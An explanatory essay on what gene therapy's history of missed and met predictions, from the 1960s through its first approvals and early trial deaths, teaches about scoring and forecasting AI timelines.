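# What gene therapy's forecasting record teaches about forecasting AI

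## What is a calibrated technology forecast, and how does a gene therapy reach patients?

Gene therapy treats disease by changing the genetic material in a patient's cells, often by adding a working copy of a faulty gene. Scientists, companies and public agencies have long predicted when it would arrive, as they have with artificial intelligence (AI). Readers need some ideas from the study of forecasting and the regulation of medicines to check these predictions against what happened and to ask whether one field's errors carry over to another.

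### Scoring forecasts

A point forecast gives a single outcome or date, such as "regulators will approve this treatment by 2030." A probability forecast gives the chance of that outcome, such as a 70% chance of approval by 2030. Some forecasters instead give a range of years, or a median, which is the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. Public promises about new technology mostly give only a date, but the usual tests of forecasting skill require probabilities.

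The best known of those tests is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The statistician Dawid used rain forecasts to explain it in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain close to 30%, and the same holds at 10%, 50% and every other value. Likewise, three quarters of a forecaster's 75% ranges should contain the true value.

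Suppose that a forecaster gives each of ten treatments a 70% chance of approval within five years, and regulators approve seven of them in time. The forecasts are calibrated because the share approved matches the stated probability. The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from outcomes by averaging the squared difference between each probability and its result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Each approval contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Seven approvals and three failures add up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.21. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. With only four approvals, the forecaster would have scored 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%.

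A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. The actual forecasts varied and scored 0.19.

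Ten forecasts are also a very small sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and four or fewer will happen about 5% of the time.

A single dated promise is not enough to test a forecaster's calibration. A scientist who says in 2000 that a treatment will be routine by 2010 may be wrong, but has stated no probability to compare with a frequency. Adding a probability would hardly help, because a single miss is compatible with a stated chance of 70% or even 90%.

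We can at least check a collection of promises for bias, a tendency to err in one direction. If we treat each promised date as the speaker's median, about half of the events should come early and half late. Dawid considers a forecaster who finds that 80% of a very large number of outcomes lie above his medians, and notes that this is extremely unlikely on the forecaster's own assumptions. The same share of late events is much stronger evidence of bias in a larger collection. Luck alone would make eight or more out of ten events late about 5% of the time, but forty or more out of fifty only about once in 84,000 times.

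Those odds assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about one technology seldom are, because the same few people make them and one bad trial can delay every product at once. Fifty late promises may therefore provide little more evidence than ten. Treating each date as the speaker's median estimate is also open to dispute, because some speakers give the best case or the date that will attract money. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation as separate problems, though both produce dates that are too early. Anyone who collects only the famous disappointments will find bias whether or not it exists, so the count should include forecasts that came true early.

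The delay ratio measures the size of a forecast's error by dividing the actual time from forecast to event by the predicted time. An engineer might say in 2000 that a new battery will be in ordinary cars by 2010. The ratio is 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5, if the battery gets there in 2025, and 0.5 if it gets there in 2005. If it is still in the laboratory in 2025, the ratio is at least 2.5 and rising. Leaving such cases out of a tally makes the forecasting record look too favourable.

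Simple averages of these ratios are misleading. If one event took twice as long as predicted and another took half as long, their ratios average 1.25, even though the errors are equal and opposite in proportion. The geometric mean (here the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1) avoids this problem, as does the median of a larger set. The ratio also doesn't show how many years late an event was. An event that took three years instead of one has a ratio of 3 and was two years late, while one that took thirty years instead of twenty has a ratio of only 1.5 but was ten years late.

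### Deciding what counts, and what to compare

Every calculation so far depends on knowing when the event happened. A resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether and when a forecast has come true. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of whether the driverless taxi firm Waymo will "expand to London". One reader might count the company's announcement, another its permission to run tests, and a third the first paid ride, and these events are months apart. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting website Metaculus asks question writers to consider whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely if the event occurred, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Gene therapy will be available by 2005" fails this test because "available" could mean that a patient has received it in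 a trial, that it is licensed, or that insurers pay for it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that long horizons make the problem worse, because the world has more time to change in ways that leave the question without a clear answer.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize forecasters for avoiding ambiguity by defining AI milestones as narrow skills such as exam performance. Their example is a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such a question is easy to settle, but they think one can learn little from the answer about AI's effects on work.

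Past events with known dates can inform new forecasts. People who plan from the details of the case at hand take what psychologists call the inside view, and they tend to be too optimistic. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, describes a procedure for it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to be informative, establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in the class. For construction projects, the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past cases. It also calls for hard evidence for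 any adjustment made because the new project seems special, since unsupported adjustments make the forecast too optimistic again.

Choosing a reference class is partly a matter of judgement. A new gene therapy could be compared with all new drugs, all treatments made from living material, or only earlier gene therapies. A narrow class contains few cases, while a wide one includes cases that behave differently. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) calls this a fundamental conflict of objectives. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* holds that the outside view is more accurate for most projects but concedes that it may miss extreme outcomes without precedent. Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about whether AI is such an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, while others think no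 earlier technology is a fair comparison.

### How a gene therapy works

A gene put directly into a cell usually does nothing, according to the US National Library of Medicine's MedlinePlus guide *How does gene therapy work?* Researchers therefore use a carrier, called a vector, to take the gene into the cell. Most vectors are viruses, which naturally enter cells. Researchers modify them so they no longer cause disease.

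The choice of virus affects how long the new gene lasts and what risks the patient faces. Retroviruses insert their genetic material into a chromosome, so a dividing cell passes the new gene on to its descendants, but an insertion in the wrong place can lead to cancer. Adenoviruses deliver a gene to the cell's nucleus without inserting it into a chromosome, and dividing cells gradually lose it. Either kind may provoke a dangerous immune response. Many developers now use adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is a different virus from adenovirus despite its name. AAV is not known to cause disease in people, and Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* describes animal experiments in which the genes it delivered stayed active for the animal's lifetime. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) describes non-viral vectors as less efficient but cheaper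 and easier to obtain.

Doctors can treat cells outside the body (*ex vivo*) or inside it (*in vivo*). In the *ex vivo* method, they remove some of the patient's cells, a laboratory exposes the cells to the vector, and doctors return the altered cells to the patient. This usually requires a separate batch for every patient. In the *in vivo* method, doctors inject the vector into the bloodstream or the affected tissue. A factory can make this product in advance, but nobody can inspect the altered cells beforehand because the vector alters them inside the patient.

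The date of the first gene therapy depends on how the term is defined. In *What is Gene Therapy?*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes a patient's own cells if a laboratory has genetically modified them. Hanna and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency excludes vaccines against infectious diseases, even those that work by delivering genetic material.

### Trials, holds and approval

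A developer who wants to test a treatment on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application, which the FDA has 30 days to review. Trials then normally run through three phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, and cover all types of drugs.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
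| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Signs of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares implies that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get beyond phase 3. This figure is a base rate, and its reference class is all new drugs.

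Gene therapy trials follow the standard phases only loosely. Of the 2,335 gene therapy trials that Hanna and colleagues counted, about a fifth combined phases 1 and 2, and only about 2% were in healthy volunteers. Since the first people to receive a gene therapy are usually ill, a small early trial can give evidence of both safety and benefit. Proof of concept, the first convincing demonstration that something can work, may therefore come years before phase 3.

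The FDA can interrupt the sequence with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a trial on hold may not treat new patients, and those already in it normally stop receiving the drug. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of injury, unqualified investigators and too little information to assess the danger. A partial hold stops only some of the work. The developer must answer every deficiency in writing, and the FDA then has 30 days to review the complete answer. The length of a hold therefore depends heavily on how long the developer takes to prepare that answer, which may require new animal studies. A hold covers trials under a particular application, so it does not in itself stop a whole field.

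To sell the treatment, the developer needs a further approval, which in the United States is a biologics license. Approval allows the treatment to be used but doesn't ensure that it will be. *Gene Therapy*, a 2025 review of work on hearing loss, lists at least seven hurdles between a therapy and its patients, including very high prices and limited insurance cover. Deployment here means regular use by the people the technology was meant for.

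How long this takes depends on when we start counting. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, count both from when publications on a drug's biological target begin to multiply and from when the drug enters trials. The same distinction applies to a whole technology. Its field timeline is the number of years it takes to yield a first approved product, and a product timeline is the number of years one product spends in trials.

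In an invented example, a technology begins in 1980, several products fail, and one that enters trials in 2000 is approved in 2008. The product timeline is 8 years and the field timeline is 28 years. If a forecaster in 1980 had assumed that trials normally take 8 years and promised a product by 1988, the forecast would have a delay ratio of 3.5, even if every trial had run on schedule.

### Milestones, and their rough counterparts in AI

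A milestone is a dated, checkable step between idea and deployment. The steps for gene therapy have approximate equivalents in AI.

| Gene therapy milestone | What has to happen | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers correct a fault in cells or animals | New method |
| First patient | Doctors treat someone under an approved protocol | Research demonstration |
| First lasting benefit | A few patients improve and stay better | Benchmark result (a score on a standard test) |
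| First approval | A regulator permits sale | Product release |
| Routine use | Eligible patients regularly receive the treatment | Regular use by the intended users |

The right-hand column resembles the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish: invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society). In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a talk on the same theme, Narayanan gives large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation.

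The match is loosest in the middle of the table. When a patient stays well, researchers have observed the outcome they wanted, if only in a few people. A benchmark score measures only indirectly the work that people want done. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the bar exam. It emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, so a high mark is weak evidence of the ability to practise law. A benchmark result can therefore arrive well before a proof of concept for the job itself.

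A regulator weighs evidence of benefit and harm and decides whether a gene therapy can go on sale, whereas an AI company can usually decide for itself when to release a product. The difference is smaller for AI in medical devices, which the FDA supervises, and for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

Routine use is hard to define for gene therapy and even harder for AI. Most gene therapies are single treatments for patients with a known diagnosis, so forecasters can in principle count how many patients are eligible and how many have been treated. An AI product may reach millions of people very quickly, and some will try it once while others work with it all day. So a forecast of "widespread use" means little unless it specifies who will use the product and how much. The delay between capability and use also varies by sector, and the *International AI Safety Report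 2026* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether it will soon shorten.

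## What was predicted for gene therapy, and what happened?

Predictions that someone would soon try gene therapy on patients came true fairly quickly, although the earliest attempts failed. Predictions of working treatments were usually much too early. In the late 1980s some scientists expected gene therapy to treat single-gene diseases within a decade, but Western regulators first approved such a treatment in 2012.

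### Early forecasts and the first patients

Scientists proposed gene therapy well before they had any means of carrying it out. According to *Gene Therapy for Bone Engineering*, the geneticist Edward Tatum suggested in 1966 that viruses could carry new genes into defective cells, and Joshua Lederberg made a similar case in the Washington Post a year later. Several prominent scientists, including the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet, rejected the whole rationale.

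W. French Anderson, who later led the first approved treatment, predicted in a 1968 speech that the "first attempts to correct genetic defects" would come "within the next few years", according to TIME's *Battler for Gene Therapy*. A newspaper covered his ideas that June, and people at the time considered him a crackpot, as Highfield (1991) recalls in *How do you define a human being?*.

He was right about the attempts. Around 1970, the American researcher Stanfield Rogers gave an animal virus to two girls with a rare enzyme deficiency, hoping it would supply the missing gene. *Historical and Clinical Experiences of Gene Therapy for Solid Cancers in China* calls this the first gene therapy trial and reports that the results were negative. Anderson gave up on gene therapy for a time in 1981 because he had no reliable way to get genes into the nuclei of mammalian cells.

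The biologist David Baltimore made a more specific forecast in 1978, which *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases* (2006) quotes. He predicted that doctors would insert a normal gene into a patient's immature bone marrow cells to cure a blood disease, but said only that they "might" try this "within the next five years". In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted something very similar on two patients in Israel and Italy, without his university's permission and without clear benefit. Nobody gave a patient gene therapy with official approval until 1990.

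Anderson wrote about the subject again in Science in 1984. Highfield says the 1990 treatment fulfilled a prediction in that article, but he mentions no deadline, so his account does not show whether the treatment came sooner or later than Anderson expected.

In the first approved experiment, in 1989, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, put a marker gene into the immune cells of cancer patients to track the cells, not as a treatment. Buderi reported at the time, in *Controversy Surrounds Gene Therapy Effort*, that even this worried many scientists, who thought it was too early to put genes into people.

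In September 1990 Anderson and his colleagues Michael Blaese and Kenneth Culver treated a four-year-old girl with ADA-SCID. Children with this inherited disease lack the enzyme adenosine deaminase, so their immune systems hardly work. The team used a retrovirus to add a working gene to immune cells called T cells, which they had taken from her blood and treated outside her body. They then treated a second girl. A year later Anderson told Highfield that the first girl's progress was clearly due to the gene therapy and that he was beginning to relax.

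The trial proved much less than that. One girl improved moderately and the other did not, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. Both kept receiving injections of the enzyme itself, so nobody could tell how much of any improvement came from the new gene. The trial did show that the procedure was feasible. Under the milestones used here, it counts as a first patient but not yet as a first lasting benefit.

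Expectations had meanwhile moved well beyond rare diseases. Anderson told TIME in 1990 that the coming trials were the first step towards what would "probably be a medical revolution". Scientific American's *Has the Era of Gene Therapy Finally Arrived?* quotes him as hoping, also in 1990, that with luck the first treatment had opened the way to attacking AIDS, cancer and heart disease. In 1991 he spoke to Highfield of injectable vectors that would let doctors treat millions of people. None of these statements had a deadline.

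*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* (Basar, Mead and colleagues, 2024) describes a view from the late 1980s that single-gene diseases would be treatable in less than a decade. This is a recollection of a general mood, written more than thirty years later, and it isn't attributed to any named person. In the mid-1990s Anderson expected gene therapy to be in regular use within 20 years, or by about 2015. Another forecast attributed to him concerns 2053, so nobody can score it yet.

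### The 1995 review

Marshall (1995), in *Gene Therapy's Growing Pains*, quotes Harold Varmus, the head of the NIH in the middle of the decade, telling a public meeting in May that there was "little or no evidence of therapeutic benefit in patients", or even in animal models. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and companies were spending more. Varmus appointed a panel to review the investment and chose members who were not running gene therapy companies or trials.

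The haematologist Stuart Orkin and the geneticist Arno Motulsky chaired the panel. Their *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (1995) found that by June 1995 the NIH had approved 106 gene transfer studies and 597 people had taken part, but no study had definitively shown that the treatment worked. It explains that although researchers called these studies clinical trials, most were small experiments without the controls needed to measure a benefit. Often very few of the patient's cells took up the gene. No one had yet used the method to correct a genetic disease permanently, even in an animal.

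The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling the results. It worried that people with cystic fibrosis might look after their lungs less carefully if they thought a cure was close, and that couples might make decisions about having children based on the same false belief. But its members all agreed that the field had long-term potential, and they wanted human studies to continue because animals often respond differently. They recommended more basic research, especially on vectors, but no special funding.

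The panel wrote, "We cannot predict when the clinical benefits of gene therapy will be realized." But it noted that transplants of bone marrow and other organs had taken more than two decades to develop, with frequent failures and widespread scepticism. Anyone who had applied that interval to gene therapy, counting from 1990, would have expected an accepted treatment some time after 2010. One case is weak evidence, and the match with 2012 may be luck, but the precedent would have been a better guide than the expectation of success within a decade.

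Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* that some researchers in industry objected to the review's tone. James Wilson, who directed a gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, was closer to the panel's position. He told TIME in 1995 that scientists were only beginning to define the basic principles they needed (*Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*). The following year he predicted an era "primarily focused on basic research" (Kreeger, *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype*).

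Four years after the review, more than 3,000 people had taken part in trials and its main finding still stood. In 1999, TIME's *Fixing the Genes* introduced gene therapy as "finally starting to live up to its promise", but in the same article Anderson conceded that there was no conclusive evidence of success against any human disease. Apparently only one trial had reached phase 3, and the brain tumour treatment it tested later failed to show a benefit. Morgan and Blaese wrote in their 1999 article *Gene Therapy* that early speculation about a quick revolution in medicine had "clearly been wrong". The admission was notable because Blaese had helped to run the 1990 trial. They then predicted that new tools would "soon be ready" for specific clinical uses.

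### Forecasts around the genome announcement

On 26 June 2000, US President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a working draft of the human genome, the complete set of human DNA. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, The Entire Human Genome Project* (2000), Clinton said that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly be able to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. He also said it was conceivable that his audience's grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. Blair expected massive advances against cancer and hereditary disease. Neither leader mentioned gene therapy or gave a date for a cure.

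Clinton did set one deadline that day, saying scientists would finish the sequence in less than three years, before the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) gives the completion date as 14 April 2003, which was just in time. It also uses the White House event as the baseline for comparing old and new hopes for gene therapy. The event is a reasonable baseline for studying public expectations, but the speeches are a poor test of anyone's ability to forecast gene therapy in particular.

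Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, was much more willing to give dates. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he reproduced his predictions for 2010 and judged that all of them had come true, with caveats. They included predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions and an American ban on genetic discrimination, which became law in 2008. He had also predicted that many family doctors and other primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine. Twenty years after the forecasts, a genetics educator consulted for a review by the biotechnology magazine GEN was less generous about a related prediction on training, saying that doctors were still not comfortable interpreting genetic information.

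The list does not mention gene therapy, but GEN credits Collins with two predictions about it: success for a few conditions by 2010, and availability for most diseases by 2040. His slides for a 2010 talk, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, show gene therapy and gene-based drugs as available for "many diseases" by 2030. The 2030 and 2040 versions may come from different lectures, but whether the forecast is judged correct could depend on which one is used.

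His articles from the period were more cautious. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, gives dates for genetic tests and new drugs but none for gene therapy, which it describes as having gone back to basic scientific questions after a series of disappointments. In Global Agenda (2003), after a death in one trial and a case of cancer in another, Collins still thought gene therapy would probably re-emerge to treat some diseases, but he did not say when.

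He was bolder about medicine in general. In 2000 he suggested that therapeutic medicine would be completely transformed "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years". *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* quotes this and points out that, as 2020 approached, it had not happened. He also expected gene-based "designer drugs" for many diseases by 2020, and Coghill, reporting on a conference for the biotechnology press, quotes him hoping that this date was too conservative. At the same conference William Haseltine, the head of Human Genome Sciences, warned that discoveries would take a long time to become medicines, saying that scientists knew perhaps a thousand causes of disease and ten cures.

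### From the first lasting benefit to approval

Clear evidence of benefit came in April 2002, when French researchers announced that several children with SCID-X1 had nearly normal immune systems about two years after gene therapy. SCID-X1 is another inherited failure of the immune system, caused by a different faulty gene. The Scientist's *Psst! Gene Therapy Research Lives* notes that the children had needed no supplementary treatment, so the new gene was the obvious explanation, as it had not been for the two American girls. The benefit lasted in most of the children, although some later developed leukaemia.

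| Year | Event | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | NIH team treats ADA-SCID | First approved treatment of a patient |
| 2000–2002 | French team treats SCID-X1 | First convincing lasting benefit |
| 2003 | China approves Gendicine for head and neck cancer | First approval anywhere |
| 2012 | European Union approves Glybera for a rare disorder of fat metabolism | First Western approval |
| 2016 | European Union approves Strimvelis for ADA-SCID | Approved treatment for the disease of the 1990 trial |
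| 2017 | US approves Kymriah for leukaemia and Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness | First US approvals |
| 2019 | US approves Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease | Treatment of infants with a often fatal condition |
| 2023 | UK and US approve Casgevy for sickle cell disease | First approved medicine to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR |
| 2024–2025 | US approves Kebilidi, Zevaskyn and Waskyra, among others | Extension to rare brain, skin and immune disorders |

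Gene therapies took decades to develop, even when the eventual product came from the same line of research. Strimvelis, a treatment for children with ADA-SCID, came 26 years after the first trial for the disease. Anderson first became interested in gene therapy because he wanted to cure sickle cell anaemia, and Casgevy, which treats it, arrived 55 years after his 1968 speech.

The date of the first approval depends on which products count as gene therapies and which country is meant. It is nine years earlier if Gendicine counts than if Glybera was the first. In 2021, GEN counted only two American approvals, Luxturna and Zolgensma, whereas Scientific American and Hilberg and colleagues treat Kymriah as the first American approval. Kymriah fits the FDA's definition because it consists of a patient's own immune cells, genetically modified to attack leukaemia. The totals vary even more. Hilberg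 and colleagues cite one count of 22 approved products in 2023 and another of more than 100, which adds other cell therapies and medicines made from RNA.

Wilson had changed his tone by then. In January 2012, encouraged by early results in the bleeding disorder haemophilia B, he predicted that the year would "usher in an era of commercial development" that would probably begin slowly and then quickly gather momentum. Medical Xpress' *Gene therapy is a 'disruptive science' ready for commercial development* (2012) reported the forecast ten months before Glybera's approval. His start date and his warning of a slow beginning were accurate, but momentum took longer to build than he predicted. By August 2017, according to Scientific American, the two products approved in Europe had achieved three sales between them. Regulators later approved treatments for haemophilia A and B, which Basar and colleagues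 call a breakthrough for gene therapy with viral vectors.

### How the predictions turned out

The delay ratios below were calculated from the dates, not taken from the speakers or the sources that quote them. The ratio for the late-1980s expectation assumes a forecast made in 1988 for 1998.

| Speaker and year | Prediction | Implied date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1968 | "First attempts to correct genetic defects" | "Next few years" | Failed attempt around 1970, approved treatment in 1990 | Met, if the failed attempt counts |
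| Baltimore, 1978 | Altered marrow cells "might be tried" | 1983 | Unauthorized attempt in 1980, approved gene therapy in 1990 | Early (0.4) or late (2.4) |
| Anderson, 1984 | First human treatment | No known deadline | 1990 | Happened, but timing unscorable |
| Unnamed scientists, late 1980s | Single-gene diseases treatable | About 1998 | First Western approval in 2012 | Late (2.4) |
| Orkin and Motulsky, 1995 | Great potential "in the long-term" | None | Lasting benefit by 2002, approvals later | Right, but undated |
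| Anderson, mid-1990s | Regular use | About 2015 | Three European sales by August 2017 | Missed |
| Wilson, 1996 | Era "primarily focused on basic research" | None | No approval until 2003 | Broadly right |
| Clinton, 2000 | Cures for Alzheimer's, cancer and other diseases | "In coming years" | Depends on the disease and on what counts as a cure | Unscorable |
| Clinton, 2000 | Finished genome sequence | Early 2003 | April 2003 | On time (1.0) |
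| Collins, about 2000, according to GEN | Gene therapy successful for a few conditions | 2010 | Benefit in trials by 2002, approved in Europe in 2012 and the US in 2017 | Met in trials, late for approval (1.2 or 1.7) |
| Collins, 2000 | "Complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" | 2015–2020 | Critics saw no such change | Missed |
| Collins, 2000 | Gene-based drugs for many diseases | 2020 | Depends on the meaning of "gene-based" | Unscorable |
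| Collins, about 2000 | Genome sequence for under $1,000 | 2030 | A company claimed this in 2014 | Early (0.5) |
| Collins, about 2000 | Gene therapy for many or most diseases | 2030 or 2040 | Not yet due | Open |
| Wilson, 2012 | Start of commercial development | 2012 | Glybera approved that year, US approvals from 2017 | Right about the start |

The two forecasts about reading DNA came true on time or early. They came from people who were also making promises about treatment, so general optimism about genetics is a poor explanation for why the treatment forecasts ran late. Sequencing already worked in 2000 and only had to become faster and cheaper. According to Collins, its cost fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Gene therapy in 2000 still lacked a vector that was both safe and effective, so nobody could know how much work remained.

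The sceptics were mostly right, but partly because their claims were hard to prove wrong. The 1995 panel and Wilson in 1996 described the state of the field accurately but gave no dates. Clinton's "coming years" is hard to prove wrong for the same reason. An old article in MIT Technology Review cites a more testable sceptical forecast from a scientist named Williamson, who thought gene therapy might work only for some single-gene disorders and was unlikely to help with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Most of the later approvals for inherited disease fit that view. The main exception to a single-gene limit is cancer, which both Gendicine and Kymriah treat.

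### How the choice of milestone changes the verdict

The accuracy of the late-1980s expectation depends heavily on the resolution criterion, because "treatable" could refer to any of the events below. The calculation again allows ten years from 1988 for the expectation to be met.

| Meaning of "treatable" | Date reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors have treated a patient in an approved trial | 1990 | 0.2 |
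| A few patients have had a lasting benefit | 2000–2002 | 1.2–1.4 |
| A Western regulator has approved a treatment | 2012 | 2.4 |
| The US has approved a treatment for an inherited disease | 2017 | 2.9 |
| Patients with most single-gene diseases can routinely get one | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 3.8 |

The same sentence therefore either came true eight years early or is already 28 years late. Gendicine is left out because it treats cancer, but a forecast about "gene therapy" in general would have come true when Gendicine was approved in 2003, at a ratio of 1.5.

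Approval is probably the fairest reading. A patient who hears that a disease is treatable expects a doctor to be able to offer something that works, and in 1990 nobody could get gene therapy outside a trial. The first row is therefore too lenient, while the last is too strict because the original expectation did not clearly cover every disease and did not mention access. Reviewers can easily be too generous to a forecast. GEN describes Collins's prediction for 2010 as coming true "just a little later than he expected", although the approvals it cites came seven and nine years after the deadline.

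### Why remembered predictions are a biased sample

These quotations are a biased sample of what people predicted, because later writers chose to repeat them largely because of how they turned out. Scientific American repeated Anderson's hopes about AIDS and heart disease in an article about hype. Highfield repeated the 1984 prediction in a profile of a man who had just fulfilled it. Selecting failed predictions makes forecasters look worse than they were, selecting successful ones makes them look better, and there is no reason to think these biases cancel out.

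Routine forecasts are easier to overlook, and anniversary articles have little reason to repeat them. Sometime after moving to the University of Southern California, Anderson told BioWorld that he hoped to have a vector for breast cancer and begin studies in primates within a year, with the next stage in two or three years. Its short deadlines and specific steps make this forecast more useful for measuring accuracy than talk of a medical revolution.

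The press also biases the record of predictions, before memory has any effect. Hilberg and colleagues examined 176 articles about gene therapy from six British and American newspapers between January 2020 and April 2023. They found consistently positive coverage and very few truly critical voices, even though experience had by then shown that prices were high and long-term effects uncertain. If reporters in the 1990s had similar preferences, newspapers printed interviews with cautious scientists less often or less prominently.

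The sample is also small and repetitive. Eight of the fifteen predictions in the table come from Anderson or Collins, and several of Collins's belong to the same set of forecasts. A fairer test would take every dated forecast in a chosen set of journals or company reports from, say, 1995, and check how each one turned out, including those no one has quoted since.

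## Were deaths and regulatory pauses the main cause of gene therapy's delay?

Gene therapy killed an 18-year-old volunteer in 1999 and gave several children leukaemia in later years. Many histories of the field attribute its delay to these events. Basar and colleagues write that the events more or less halted development until a recent revival, and *Viral vector platforms within the gene therapy landscape* links the 1999 death to a decade-long decline in related studies. Goswami, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle*, describe safety problems and patchy regulation that led to a sharp fall in research funding.

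The accidents set gene therapy back, but they probably explain less of the delay than the poor vectors, which also helped cause the accidents.

### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the lack of a liver enzyme lets ammonia build up in the blood. He joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania institute directed by James Wilson. The researchers put a working OTC gene into an adenovirus and infused the virus into the artery that supplies the liver. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* describes six groups of three or four people, with doses rising from 2 billion to 600 billion viral particles per kilogram of body weight. Gelsinger was in the group that received the highest dose.

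Gelsinger's immune system reacted to the protein shell of the virus. He had a severe inflammatory reaction within 24 hours and died of multiple organ failure four days after the infusion, according to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*. His blood level of IL-6, a protein that drives inflammation, rose and stayed high. Another participant who received the same dose had only a brief rise in IL-6 and survived. The reason for the difference is still unknown, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*, which describes a later experiment with blood that Gelsinger had given before treatment. Researchers mixed the blood with the vector and added immune cells, which released very large amounts of IL-6. Something already in his blood may therefore have primed the reaction.

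There had been warnings that the therapy was dangerous. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys given it had died with similar liver damage. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that the FDA found the study's sponsors had reported two monkey deaths late and had failed to stop the trial after two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* adds that the trial included ineligible patients and that the researchers had a financial interest in good results.

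The trial stopped immediately. The FDA then put the institute's other trials on hold, with no end date, until the institute could show that it could supervise them properly. In February 2002 the agency moved to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs. Its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing (NOOH)* (2002) alleged that he had repeatedly and deliberately broken federal rules. Researchers elsewhere now had to send the FDA their safety monitoring plans before starting an experiment, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* bulletin. But the agency did not order a general stop to gene therapy.

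The vector used in the trial reached only about 1% of patients' liver cells, although in mice it had restored 80–90% of the enzyme's activity. Even if Gelsinger had lived, the researchers would have needed a much better way to get the gene into a human liver.

### The leukaemias in the SCID-X1 trials

The French SCID-X1 trial gave gene therapy its first convincing success. Nine of the eleven participants recovered a working immune system. Two of the children then developed leukaemia, both about 34 months after treatment.

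The treatment gave blood-forming stem cells the gene they lacked, which makes part of a receptor that T cells need to grow. A retrovirus inserted the gene into the cells' chromosomes at sites nobody could choose. In a few cells it landed inside or just beside LMO2, a gene that is active in blood stem cells but normally silent in mature T cells. A retroviral vector has strong genetic switches at its ends, and *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* explains how these can turn on a nearby cancer-promoting gene. *LMO2 at 25 years* describes how they kept LMO2 active in those cells. The affected cells multiplied along with the other corrected T cells, and some probably acquired further mutations until one line of descendants grew out of control.

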